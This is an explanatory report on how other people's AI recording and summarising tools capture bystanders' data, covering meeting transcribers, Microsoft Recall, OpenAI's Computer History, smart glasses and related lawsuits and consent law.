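# Bystander data exposure from other people's AI recording and summarising tools

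## What do AI capture tools record about people who do not use them?

AI capture tools are programs and devices that record or read a user's surroundings, screen or messages so that an AI system can transcribe, search or summarise the material. They include video call transcribers, assistants that summarise email, and glasses with built-in cameras. Much of this material comes from people who never installed the tools or agreed to their terms, and who may not know they are running.

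The *user* is the person who runs the tool. The *vendor* is the company that makes it and, in many cases, receives the data on its own servers. There is often also a *deploying organisation*, such as an employer or a clinic, which pays for the account and chooses the settings. A *bystander* is anyone who does not operate the tool but whose words, image or data it captures.

That last definition is wider than the one common in research on cameras. *BLINDSPOT* (Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, 2025), a paper on blurring strangers' faces, defines a bystander as any non-user in the device's field of view who has not explicitly consented. This excludes the client at the other end of a phone call, who is not a bystander in the everyday sense either. But the client, like the stranger in the picture, has no account and no settings. Most privacy controls are on the device, so its owner has to use them on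 the bystander's behalf, a problem Al Aaraj and Markopoulou call the "agency gap".

Bystanders differ in how much they can know about a recording and do about it. The other party to a conversation is best placed, because they may see a notice and can object. Someone who is only in the room or in view, such as a colleague at the next desk or a passer-by, may have no dealings with the user. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium that the French data protection authority prepared for the G7 regulators, says that getting consent from people in the background can be practically impossible.

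A person whom others only mention, such as a job applicant or a patient, is even worse off because they are not there to see a pop-up or recording light. What people say about them may also be the most sensitive part of the conversation. The sender of a message is absent too. They wrote for one reader, but that reader's software may later pass the text to a company the sender has never dealt with.

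### Five routes and their spread

Capture tools reach these people by five main routes:

- Snapshots are automatic screenshots that a computer keeps so that the user can search them later, as Microsoft's Recall does. Anything other people have sent to that screen goes into the archive with the rest.
- A meeting bot is a transcriber that joins a video call as a visible participant. Otter.ai, a Californian company, sells one of the best known.
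- Device-side capture takes the sound of a call from the user's own microphone and speakers, so no extra name appears in the participant list. Granola works in this way.
- Assistants that read messages process incoming email or chat in order to sort, summarise or answer it.
- Wearables, such as the Ray-Ban Meta glasses or a recording pendant, pick up the faces and voices around the wearer. According to CNIL, manufacturers now aim for glasses that nobody can tell from ordinary ones.

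Most figures on the spread of these tools count users or sales, so the number of bystanders can only be guessed from them. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in August 2026, and 16% used it daily, but these figures cover all kinds of AI. Data on capture tools are scarcer and older. Voronoi, a site that republishes data as charts, shows Gallup survey results in which 12% used meeting assistants or transcription tools and 9% used email or communication tools. These appear to be percentages of employees who already use AI, who made up 45% of the workforce in the third quarter of 2025, according to Gallup. If so, only about one employee in twenty used a meeting assistant or transcription tool. TechRadar's *Younger workers are skipping meetings* reports a higher figure from the research firm Software Finder, with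 19% of workers frequently using AI to take meeting notes.

Far more people have sat in a meeting with an AI notetaker than use one. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* (2026) describes a July 8, 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, in which 33.4% said that an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings. Another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. The survey was a small online poll for a law firm, Kolmogorov Law, and its questions differ from Gallup's, so the two numbers do not give a ratio of bystanders to users. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction, because one user can record everyone in a meeting.

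Vendors' own totals are less helpful because they don't show how many people without an account spoke in the recorded meetings. In August 2025, Otter claimed about 25 million users and more than 1 billion meetings, according to Michigan Public's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations*. A 2026 company press release, *Otter.ai Names Alex Gay Chief Marketing Officer*, gives over 40 million users but still "1 billion+" meetings, which suggests that the meeting total is more a marketing figure than an actual count.

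Sales of smart glasses are growing faster than those of any other tool covered here. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban Meta glasses with Meta, reports in its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) that it sold more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) estimates that vendors shipped about 2.25 million smart glasses without displays in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.7 million in all of 2024, and forecasts 13.6 million for 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smart Glasses Model Shipments Tracker H1 2026 Update* (2026) reports that shipments grew 212% year on year in the first half of 2026, with Meta accounting for about 84% of them. Sales and shipment figures do not measure how often owners film other people.

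### What happens to the data

Meeting transcribers take the most steps to turn what they capture into a stored record, and most other tools follow some of the same steps. A transcriber first records the sound, and sometimes the picture. It may also collect metadata that ties what people said to individual speakers, calendars and notes, according to *AI Meeting Assistants*, a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026). Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. A screen recorder instead reads the words in its screenshots, while email is already text.

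Next the software works out who said what. It can take names from the meeting platform or tell voices apart by their sound. Many notetakers derive a *voiceprint* for each speaker, according to ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), an Associated Press story. A voiceprint is a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker, as a fingerprint can, and some voiceprints unlock bank accounts. Even without a voiceprint, labelling matters to bystanders because it attaches their names to remarks that would otherwise be anonymous.

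A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, then writes a summary and a list of tasks, and an index makes the text searchable along with every earlier meeting. Thomas and Pregasen note that some tools also measure how long each participant talked, how fast, and in what mood.

These tools usually store what they capture on the vendor's servers, though a screen recorder can keep its archive on the user's own machine. Vendors are often vague about how long they keep the material. Otter's *Data retention policy* gives no number of days and states only that Otter keeps personal information "for as long as necessary" for its purposes or as the law requires.

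The record can then reach other people and other software. The tool may email the summary to everyone on the invitation, and according to Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026), participants increasingly learn from this email that a notetaker was there. The user can also connect the archive to other software. TechIntelPro's *Otter.ai Evolves to $100B Conversational Knowledge Engine Category* (2026) lists an expanded MCP server among Otter's new features. An MCP server is a standard connector that lets outside AI programs query stored data.

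Finally, the vendor may use the material to train its models, or have staff listen to recordings to check them. Usually only the user gives permission for this. Otter asks users to tick a box before anyone reviews a recording manually, and eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports that the company makes users responsible for getting the "necessary permissions" from everyone else. Deleting the transcript may not undo these uses. Thomas and Pregasen point out that even when a customer owns a transcript, the contract can let the vendor build analytics and AI models from it and keep "de-identified" data, meaning data without details that identify a person.

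### One call, five people

Suppose Anna, who works for a software firm, runs a meeting bot on a one-hour video call with her colleague Ben and three people from a client, Carla, Dmitri and Elif. Carla is the host. At one point they discuss the poor work of Farid, a contractor who is not on the call.

Anna's data may pass through a dozen companies, although she deals with only one vendor. Fellow (2025), which sells a meeting transcriber, publishes a list of its suppliers, last updated in May 2025. Recall AI (unrelated to Microsoft's Recall) supplies the bots, Fly.io hosts them, and AssemblyAI transcribes the recordings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Groq and Together.ai provide language models, Amazon provides the cloud servers, and two other companies handle search and email. A call may not involve all of them, and a customer's administrator can switch off the AI suppliers. Fellow says that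 AI suppliers delete the data immediately and do not train on it. It also promises on the same page that meeting data is "never shared with AI models", which is hard to reconcile with the list unless "shared" means "used for training".

With a vendor of this kind, Anna's hour could leave the following copies.

| Copy | Who holds or handles it | What Ben, Carla, Dmitri and Elif can do |
|---|---|---|
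| Recording of the hour | Bot supplier during the call, then the vendor's cloud storage | Object or leave if they notice the bot; they cannot delete the file |
| Transcript with names | Transcription company, then the vendor | Read it if Anna shares it |
| Voiceprints, with some vendors | Vendor | Nothing, and they may not know of them |
| Summary and task list | Language-model company, then the vendor | Read it if Anna or her settings send it |
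| Search index | Vendor and its search supplier | Nothing |
| Emailed summaries | Email supplier, then each recipient's mailbox | Delete the copy in their own mailbox |
| Exports to other software | Anna's employer and any AI tool she connects | Nothing, unless Anna tells them |
| Usage data and analytics | Vendor, and in part Anna's employer | Nothing |
| Material for training or human review, if the settings allow it | Vendor | Ask Anna to refuse |

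The four differ in what they can find out and do about the recording. Carla, as host, can turn the bot away or remove it. She may also be the only one asked for permission, since Michigan Public reports that Otter's tool typically asks the host and, by default, no one else. Ben may be able to open the transcript in his firm's shared workspace, and delete it if an administrator has given him that right, but his manager may also see how much he talked. Dmitri has dialled in by phone and has no participant list. Elif joins ten minutes late and misses any announcement Anna made. Any of the four can ask Anna afterwards to delete the recording, though they then depend on her to do it, whereas Farid does not know there is anything to delete.

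A bot can also keep recording after its user leaves the meeting. If Anna leaves and her bot stays, she receives whatever the clients say once they believe they are alone. Something similar happened in 2024, when Otter sent an engineer what a group of investors had said after he left.

If Anna had used device-side capture instead, the bot supplier would drop out of the table, but most of the other rows would stay. Carla would still have the same problem, but there would be no bot to remove. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told ABC News that in this case one can only hope the other person mentions it. People often do not mention it. KEYT reports that of the 167 workers in the July 2026 survey who had encountered a notetaker, 34.7% said they were always asked first, 36.5% said only sometimes, 25.1% said never, and 3.6% learned of the recording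 afterwards. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 7.6 points either way, but even at the top of that range, fewer than half were always asked.

### Why this is not the same as taking notes

Ben could have taken notes on the call by hand, and nobody would have thought to ask his permission. His notes would be a selection in his own words, with no recording of anyone's voice. If Carla later disputed them, it would be her memory against his. They would most likely stay in a drawer, where no one could search them together with two years of other meetings, and no outside company would have a copy.

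Thomas and Pregasen write that speech that was "once oral and ephemeral" can become a lasting, searchable record of the organisation. In a lawsuit, the recording, transcript, summary, task list and AI analysis may each count as evidence, and one may contradict another. An exact record can also help a bystander. If Anna misquotes Carla, the transcript will show it, provided that Carla can get hold of it. A tape recorder also kept every word, but somebody had to listen to the tape to find a remark. With a transcriber, one person's remark can be found among hundreds of hours of speech with almost no effort, and this seems a larger break with the past than the recording itself.

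### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers now describe these tools in terms taken from recording laws that predate AI. *Interception* roughly means using a device to obtain the contents of a communication, usually while it is under way. A *wiretap statute* forbids interception without the required consent. *One-party consent*, the US federal rule, requires only one participant's agreement, so Anna's is generally enough for the whole call. *All-party consent*, which California requires for confidential conversations, means that Ben, Carla, Dmitri and Elif must agree too. Farid's agreement doesn't count under either rule because he is not a party to the call. In the survey that KEYT describes, 35% of workers already knew that some states require everyone's consent, and 41.8% did not know that recording laws applied to work meetings.

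People can consent to a recording only if they know about it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* advises vendors to notify participants before recording begins, for instance with a pop-up, a banner or an entry in the participant list. None of these would reach Dmitri on his phone. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* recommends that organisations deploying these tools check whether their way of getting consent covers participants who do not use them.

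It also matters whether the vendor counts as a listener, because Anna's consent covers only Anna and the audio goes to a company that was not on the call. The law firm ZwillGen's *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* summarises the case against Otter. The plaintiffs call Otter a third-party eavesdropper because, they say, it receives the audio on its own servers and trains its systems on it. The opposing view is that a transcriber is merely the customer's tool, like a tape recorder.

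The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, divides the roles differently. The *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and the *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. On the example call, Anna's employer would normally be the controller and the vendor its processor. If Elif asked the vendor to delete her words, the vendor would probably refer her to Anna's employer. If the vendor trained its own models on the call for its own purposes, it would very likely become a controller for that use. A private person can also be a controller. CNIL explains that someone who films with smart glasses for purely personal purposes may fall outside these rules, but usually becomes a controller if they post the footage publicly, and then needs a valid legal ground for using other people's data.

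## How does a screen recorder end up keeping other people's private messages?

Recall, Microsoft's snapshot tool for Windows 11, keeps copies of the emails, chats and photographs that other people send to the user. The senders cannot see or delete these copies.

### How Recall works

According to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a guide for IT administrators, Recall takes a snapshot periodically if the screen has changed since the last one. *Signal Blocks Windows 11 Recall* (Clarke, 2025) puts the interval at roughly three seconds. Software on the computer then extracts the text from each snapshot, analyses the images and stores the results in a vector database, a kind of index that lets people search by meaning as well as by exact words. Someone who once looked at a red sofa online can type "sofa", get back a snapshot of the page and copy the text from it.

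Users can also search Recall for people. Microsoft says that Recall does not use facial recognition, but it can still connect a picture with a named person through context, such as the number on an athlete's shirt or, presumably, a name at the top of a chat window.

Windows encrypts the snapshots and the index, protects the keys with a security chip, and unlocks the archive only after the user signs in through Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system. Setting up Recall requires a face or fingerprint scan, but after that a PIN is enough, according to Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025).

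By default, Recall keeps snapshots until they fill the space Windows has set aside, then deletes the oldest first. That space is 25 GB on a computer with 256 GB of storage and 150 GB on one with 1 TB or more. Users can instead set a time limit of between 30 and 180 days. They can also pause Recall, delete snapshots and list apps or websites for it to skip. By default, it leaves out copy-protected films and private browsing in the main browsers. It never records sound or continuous video.

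### From the 2024 launch to late 2026

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024. According to Clarke, the first version was on by default and stored its data in plain text that other programs on the computer could read. Security researchers objected loudly. In June, days before the feature was due on new PCs, Microsoft delayed the release so that volunteers who test early versions of Windows would get it first, as ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* reported. The redesigned version added encryption and required each user to opt in. It reached testers in November 2024 and all Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI chip, on April 25, 2025.

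Microsoft still labels Recall a preview, and it still runs only on Copilot+ PCs. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (April 2026) put the share of Windows 11 PCs able to run it at under 10%. The share using it must be smaller, because users have to opt in and Microsoft removes Recall by default from computers that an organisation manages.

Microsoft's plans for Recall are unclear. GeekWire cites a January 2026 report of a "major Copilot and Recall rethink", but a month later Microsoft was promoting Recall as a reason to buy a new PC, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft says 2026 is the moment for AI PCs* (2026). In October, Huculak's *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (2026) reported that the company was testing an app that saves only what the user selects. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes Pantheon as a cloud program with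 no launch date. Such an app would capture far fewer of other people's messages than Recall does, but those it captured would presumably end up on a server.

### A message with a timer

Suppose Carla, the client who hosted the video call in the earlier example, sends Anna a WhatsApp message saying that she is starting chemotherapy and has not told her firm. Carla has set the chat to delete messages after 24 hours. Anna reads the message on her laptop, where she turned on Recall months ago to help find old web pages.

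1. Within seconds of Anna opening the chat, Recall saves a picture of the screen, including Carla's name and message.
2. The laptop reads the text in the picture and adds it to the index.
3. A day later, WhatsApp deletes the message from Carla's phone and from Anna's devices.
4. The snapshot stays where it is. It belongs to Windows, and WhatsApp's timer has no effect on it.
5. Two months later, Anna searches for "Carla" to find a contract, and the message comes up.

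Kaspersky confirms that Recall saves self-destructing WhatsApp and Signal chats if they are open on the screen, and that it keeps view-once photos even if only one person in the conversation uses Recall. Signal has since blocked this by default. The 2024 version did the same, and *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, a question-and-answer text about that version, adds that messages people deleted by hand also stayed in the database. The later redesign made the archive harder to break into and added a filter for items such as passwords and card numbers, but Recall still saved disappearing messages.

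Carla already ran the risk that Anna would take a screenshot or photograph her laptop with a phone, and no timer can stop a recipient who is determined to keep a message. But most recipients are not determined to keep anything, and without Recall, Carla's message would disappear unless Anna acted to save it. Recall keeps the message without any action from Anna, who may mean no harm and may not even remember that Recall is on.

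Carla cannot find out, either. An icon in Anna's taskbar shows that Recall is saving snapshots, but Digital Watch's *Microsoft Recall raises privacy alarm again* notes that the people whose messages it saves get neither an automatic warning nor a way to opt out. Turning Recall off on her own computer would not help Carla, who may not even own a Windows PC.

Recall does not capture sound, so Kaspersky overstates the risk when it warns that Recall will save "a full recording" of a Zoom or Teams call with automatic transcription. Recall can, however, save images of the participants and of the transcript as it scrolls past, which may include most of what people said.

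### What the sensitive-content filter catches

Recall's filter is on by default and is meant to discard any snapshot showing sensitive information. Microsoft's *Recall sensitive information filtering* lists well over a hundred types, almost all of them numbers or codes, such as identity card numbers, tax numbers, bank account numbers, credit card numbers and passwords. The list has no entry for a diagnosis or a private conversation, so even a filter that worked perfectly would let Carla's message through.

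Recall's filter misses some sensitive information. The journalist Avram Piltch tested the preview version for the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. The filter blocked the card fields on the payment pages of two online shops. It missed a card number in a Notepad window, even with the words "Capital One Visa" next to it, a Social Security number in a loan application, and a web form Piltch had built with an explicit request for a credit card number. Microsoft replied that it would keep improving the filter and asked users to report what it missed.

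Piltch tested Recall again for The Register in August 2025, after the general release. The filter usually worked when the screen showed a telling keyword, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* adds that the filter hid a bank's account numbers but kept the screens showing the balance and deposits. Kaspersky found that the filter did not recognise private windows in the Vivaldi browser or remote sessions through the popular program AnyDesk.

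These were small manual tests, so they do not give an error rate. They suggest that the filter would do worse in chats than on payment pages, because people often send a friend a password without a label.

### How Signal and others block Recall

Signal, an encrypted messaging service, decided not to rely on Microsoft's filter. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) announced the Screen security setting on May 21, 2025. The setting is on by default in Signal's desktop app for Windows 11 and uses the same copy-protection flag as film and television services. When an app sets this flag on its window, Windows shows the window on the monitor as usual but leaves its contents out of every screenshot, including Recall's.

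Signal used the flag because it had no better option. According to jlund, Microsoft launched Recall without settings that would let developers easily keep their apps out of it. Microsoft excludes private browser windows by default, and jlund argues that private messages deserve at least the same care.

The flag also blocks useful kinds of screen capture. Screen readers and magnifiers, which blind and visually impaired people rely on, may stop working properly. Signal therefore lets users turn the setting off, after a warning. But if a user who needs a screen reader turns the setting off and runs Recall, Recall will archive their contacts' messages again. The user could prevent this by adding Signal to Recall's list of apps to skip, although they would have to know the list exists.

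The setting also works only on the computer where it is switched on. Carla's copy of Signal can keep her own PC from capturing the chat, but not Anna's. In a group of ten, one member running Recall with Screen security off is enough to preserve what the other nine write. It helps that the setting is on by default, because most people never change defaults, but a sender has to trust that everyone in the chat has left it on.

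In July 2025, the Brave browser also began blocking Recall by default, in version 1.81, using a different Windows function, according to TechSpot's *Privacy apps Signal, Brave, and AdGuard push back against Windows Recall* (2025). This also protects other people's messages in webmail or web chats if the recipient reads them in Brave. AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker, added its own block the same month. Kaspersky recommends that Recall users manually exclude their private messaging apps and, "for ethical reasons", all video conferencing apps.

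When Clarke wrote in May 2025, Microsoft had not publicly said whether it would give developers a formal way to exclude their apps. Its guidance still refers developers to the general methods for preventing screen capture that Signal used. Employers have a more precise option. They can connect Recall to data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material, and Recall will then cut a single window out of a snapshot and keep the rest. Recall can therefore leave out one chat window without breaking anyone's screen reader, but the recipient's employer, not the sender, can request this.

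### Does it help that snapshots stay on the device?

Microsoft's main answer to critics is that the archive never leaves the computer. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* states that Recall needs no internet connection to save or analyse snapshots, does not share them with Microsoft or third parties, and does not show them to other people who use the same PC. A meeting bot, by contrast, may pass an hour of conversation through a dozen companies. If Carla were worried that Microsoft would read about her illness or train AI models on it, local storage would largely address that worry.

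But Carla set a timer because she wanted no copy to exist after a day. Anna's laptop still has an encrypted copy, which Anna can read, as can anyone who knows or guesses her PIN. Kaspersky mentions a reviewer who asked his girlfriend to find a particular Signal chat in his Recall archive, which took her five minutes. Tom's Hardware opened a Recall archive from another computer, using the remote access program TeamViewer.

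Malware is the more serious threat. In April 2026 the Swiss security specialist Alexander Hagenah published TotalRecall Reloaded, a program that copies snapshots and their text from the redesigned Recall without breaking the encryption. According to The BL:UF, the tool waits until the user has signed in with Windows Hello and then takes the data from a less protected program that displays it. The tool needs no administrator rights, and another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, found that it set off no antivirus alerts.

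Microsoft says this does not bypass any security boundary, since the program runs as a user who has already signed in. That is a fair point by the usual rules of computer security, because malware on Anna's account could also read a chat while she has it open. For Carla, though, Recall makes a large difference to what a thief would find, because without it, malware that arrives in March cannot take a message that disappeared in January.

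Snapshots can also leave the device. In the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries), users can export their snapshots to other apps and websites. *Manage Recall* describes two options, a one-off export of up to the whole archive and a continuous export of everything from then on, with a reminder every 30 days. Windows encrypts the exported files, but the user can give the receiving company a code to open them. Users can also attach screenshots when they send Microsoft feedback about Recall. Anna has to choose to do any of this, but she doesn't need Carla's agreement. If Anna acts purely as a private person, the GDPR's household exemption may leave Carla without a legal right to object.

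Local storage protects the user's data from the vendor much better than it protects the sender's data from the user or from anyone who gets into the user's computer.

### Computer History, which sends text to a server

OpenAI has a similar tool for Macs called Computer History, which is part of the ChatGPT app. It came out on August 13, 2026 and replaced Chronicle, an earlier preview that took screenshots. Computer History reads the text on the screen through the Mac's accessibility features, which are designed for screen readers, and logs clicks, typing and switches between apps. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* quotes a statement from OpenAI that the tool "does not capture your screen or audio". It is off by default, and users choose which apps and websites it covers.

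A recorder that works without pictures can still send just as much data off the computer. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that the app keeps the raw log on the Mac for up to 48 hours and periodically sends it to OpenAI's servers, where an AI model summarises it. The app saves the summaries on the Mac as plain text files, which any app can open. OpenAI says it does not train on these background exchanges and keeps them only where the law requires it. But when ChatGPT later uses a summary in a conversation, OpenAI stores that summary under the same rules as chats.

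If Anna used a Mac with Computer History covering WhatsApp, the archive might contain a line saying that she had read about Carla's chemotherapy, but there would be no image of Carla's message. OpenAI's servers would have processed the message to produce that line. Computer History keeps less of Carla's exact wording than Recall does, but it shares the substance with one more company and stores it with weaker protection. Kaspersky notes that the other people in a chat do not know about the extra copy, and that a self-destructing chat does not help them unless the messaging app marks its window as private. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises users to pause collection for sensitive work and, in some cases, for communications with other people, which again leaves the decision to Anna.

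## How do meeting transcribers record people who never signed up?

Meeting transcribers, like screen recorders, rely on the user to protect other people, but transcribers capture far more of what those people say. When a transcriber joins a call as a bot, the other participants have a chance to notice it, whereas a tool that runs on the user's device may give them no sign that it is there. Otter is known for its bot and Granola for having none, and people without accounts have sued both companies. Much of the detail on how the two tools treat such people comes from those lawsuits, which give only the plaintiffs' side.

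### Otter's bot and the linked calendar

Once an Otter user links a calendar to the service, its bot can join the video calls listed there without anyone pressing a button. Barnes & Thornburg warns that one click on a sign-in screen is sometimes enough to give Otter access to a user's calendar, email and chat. According to the firm, the bot then joins every meeting in the calendar, even those the user has declined. Otter also emails the notes to the other attendees and prompts them to link their own accounts.

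The calendar link can stay active after a user stops using Otter. Carleton College's *An Uninvited Guest* describes a meeting that Otter transcribed, reportedly without anyone there having turned it on. The college warned that anyone who had ever connected a calendar might still be sending a bot to meetings. If Anna connected hers while trying Otter for a week in 2024, her bot may join a call with Carla, Dmitri and Elif in 2026. Otter's terms make Anna responsible for getting their permission, but she can't ask in advance if she doesn't know the bot is coming.

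When a transcription bot joins a meeting, the other participants may see only an extra name in the participant list. Otter's bot normally asks only the host for permission, and according to the complaint in *Brewer v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025), it may not ask even the host if they have linked their own Otter account. Otter can email participants before a scheduled meeting, but only if the user or the user's employer has turned that setting on. The complaint also alleges that the bot does not tell participants that their words go straight to Otter or give them a link to the company's privacy policy.

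Participants who notice the bot can do little about it. Only the host and the Otter user can remove it, and the Otter user does so from the Otter website, according to Clemson University's *Otter.AI with Zoom*. Everyone else has to ask one of them or leave. This is a design choice, since Brewer's lawyers point out that Read.ai, a competitor, lets any participant stop the recording, even without an account.

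A participant without an account cannot delete the recording afterwards, and even an employer may struggle to. Barnes & Thornburg warns that revoking Otter's access to a company's systems does not erase what Otter has already captured.

Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, sued the company on August 15, 2025 over a Zoom meeting that February in which another participant had used its bot. He alleges that he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, as opposed to the person using it, would obtain and keep what he said, and that nobody told him Otter would train its software on it. Michigan Public described the claim as one of secret recording, but Brewer does not allege in the complaint that the bot was hidden. Someone who sees a notetaker and stays on the call has arguably accepted a recording, but it is much harder to argue that they have agreed to let the company train software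 on their words.

Brewer wants to represent everyone in the United States who has no Otter account but whose conversations Otter has captured since August 2023. The court has joined his case with three similar ones. Otter argued that it merely provides a service to the people in the meeting, but a federal judge rejected that argument in August 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026).

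### Granola, which sends no bot

Granola picks up whatever sound the computer plays, so it works with almost any calling software, as PPC Land's *Granola sued for recording meetings without consent to train AI models* explains in its account of the second lawsuit, *Chamberlain v. Granola*. It can also record people talking in a room. A transcription company turns the sound into text as people speak. Granola then keeps the text and discards the sound.

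Granola tells customers that other participants "will not see any additional attendee" and calls this part of its "privacy-first design", which presumably refers to the user's privacy rather than the other participants'.

A Granola user can notify the others with a message in the meeting chat when transcription starts, or with a badge on the user's video. Neither is on by default, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The chat message links to a live list of everyone in the meeting who is using Granola. Granola repeats the message for latecomers, so it would reach Elif, who joined ten minutes late, but not Dmitri, who dialled in by phone. The badge disappears when the user's camera is off, so Granola makes employers enable the chat message first.

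On Google Meet, the chat message needs a browser extension, and on a Mac, the Zoom version needs an extra system permission. Employers on Granola's Enterprise plan can make both notices mandatory for their staff. Google Workspace Marketplace's *Granola for Google Calendar* (2025) describes a stricter, optional add-on that makes people click through a consent page before they can join the call.

If Anna has turned on none of this, Carla sees nothing, and it is up to Anna or her employer to delete the record. Granola keeps transcripts indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, which individual users can make as short as a day. The limit applies only to the transcript, so the AI-written notes of what Carla said remain. Granola's *Privacy Policy* (2026) tells people whose data the company handles for a customer to send their requests to that customer.

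Granola's documentation also makes users responsible for getting participants' consent, and its *Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to break recording laws. If Granola breached those terms, it would owe a user at most $100 under them.

Tarra Chamberlain, who lives in Florida, sued on July 30, 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) summarises her claim as one of secret interception. She alleges that Granola deliberately hides its presence and markets the absence of a bot. Her lawyers quote the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." They also cite its argument that visible bots change how people behave, especially in client calls and interviews. Visible bots probably do have that effect, which is a reason for users to prefer a silent tool and for everyone else to want a warning.

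PPC Land's account of the complaint describes Granola as joining scheduled calls automatically. This looks doubtful because, according to Granola's documentation, the user has to click to start each recording.

Granola had not yet responded in court when PPC Land and Barnes & Thornburg wrote about the case. On its website, it calls transparency "a design principle". An earlier Granola guide offered the chat message for Google Meet and Zoom and the badge for Macs. Later versions also offer the message for Microsoft Teams and the badge for Windows. The guides are undated, so the change may have had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Individual users can still leave both notices off.

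Otter's Chrome extension, *Record and transcribe meetings*, can also record a Google Meet call without a bot, a feature the company said it had repaired in March 2025. A participant list that shows no bot therefore doesn't rule out Otter or Granola.

### Training on other people's words

Transcription software improves with training on more speech, and ZwillGen observes that the easiest data for an AI company to get is the data its product already handles. On a five-person call, people other than the user usually do most of the talking.

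Otter trains its models on "de-identified" audio from customers' meetings and on transcripts that may contain personal information, according to its September 2024 privacy policy, which Brewer's lawyers quote. Otter asks for users' explicit permission only for manual review of particular recordings, so automated training seems to go ahead without it.

Otter does not explain how it de-identifies audio, according to the complaint, and Brewer's lawyers doubt that the process removes confidential information. Taking the speaker's name off a recording does not remove the names and figures that people say aloud.

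Granola trains on anonymised data by default on its free and Business plans, where each user has to opt out individually, although its privacy policy refers to training on the data of users who have "opted in". On the Enterprise plan, training is off by default. Granola's contracts bar outside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from training on the data.

Opting out of Granola's training works only from that moment on. Granola cannot guarantee that it didn't use earlier meetings, and according to its policy, nobody can extract specific data from a model once training is complete. Carla cannot opt out at all, because the setting belongs to Anna's account. Chamberlain's lawyers say the same is true of everyone without an account.

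Fireflies, whose notetaker also announces itself in meetings, has taken the opposite position. *Updates to Our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service & Data Processing Addendum* (2026), a summary the company published in March, says that Fireflies does not train AI models on meeting content or allow its suppliers to do so. The company still faces lawsuits over voiceprints, but its blanket promise not to train, if kept, protects Carla as much as Anna, because nobody has to find a setting first.

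### What people say after someone leaves

The best-known mishaps with these tools exposed the people who had chosen to use them. In September 2024, Alex Bilzerian, an AI researcher and engineer, wrote on X that a venture capital firm had used Otter to record a Zoom meeting with him. Otter then emailed him a transcript that included hours of the investors' private conversation after he left, with confidential details about their business. Bilzerian told The Washington Post that he called off the deal. Otter replied that users control who receives their transcripts and can switch off automatic sharing.

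Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist in New Jersey, alleges that something similar happened when Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services dismissed her on February 3, 2025, less than three months after she started. The Employer Handbook, an employment law blog, describes her complaint. An administrator had turned on Fireflies to take notes during the video call, and the three company representatives kept talking after Waninger left. Fireflies later emailed her a link to the transcript. In it, a manager discussed "what our ideal person looks like" for her old job and added, "[h]opefully a relatively strapping young man."

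Waninger sued for sex discrimination on August 12, 2026. She alleges that she had performed well and that the only explanation she received was that it was not "working out". No court has yet ruled on her allegations.

In both accounts, the software apparently did what its settings allowed. It kept recording after its users considered the meeting over, stopped only when the call ended, and then sent the result to someone who had been on the call. Asking everyone for consent at the start would not have prevented this, because the investors and the managers could all have agreed to the recording and forgotten about it half an hour later.

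Granola would have been less likely to cause either incident, because its notes are private until the user shares them. But it can keep transcribing if the meeting runs over or the user forgets to click "End". According to PPC Land, Chamberlain's lawyers allege that when a user posts a Granola note to Slack, a workplace chat service, the summary stays visible there even after the user makes the note private again.

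### In the doctor's office

Some clinics now use similar software, often called an ambient scribe, to record appointments and draft notes for the patient's file. Holland & Knight lists these tools among the newer targets of wiretap lawsuits.

In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego in November 2025, Jose Saucedo alleges that his doctor's office recorded an appointment that July without asking him. Sharp, a Californian hospital group, used software from Abridge. Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes of his visit, which included a statement that he had been told about it and had agreed to it. According to his complaint, neither was true, and other patients' files contain similar statements.

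If Saucedo is right, his medical file records consent he never gave, which is worse than a missing notice. A patient who doesn't read the notes would not know there was anything to dispute.

Vendors of general transcribers also leave notice and consent to clinics. Granola allows the recording of protected health information only on its Enterprise plan, under a special contract that US health privacy law requires, and the contract does not cover its phone or wearable apps. The clinic must give any notice and obtain any consent that the law demands before recording a patient. Granola promises not to train on health information without "the User's express consent", but the user is the healthcare provider. The clause does not require the patient's consent, although a clinic could ask for it.

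### Why transcripts turn up in later disputes

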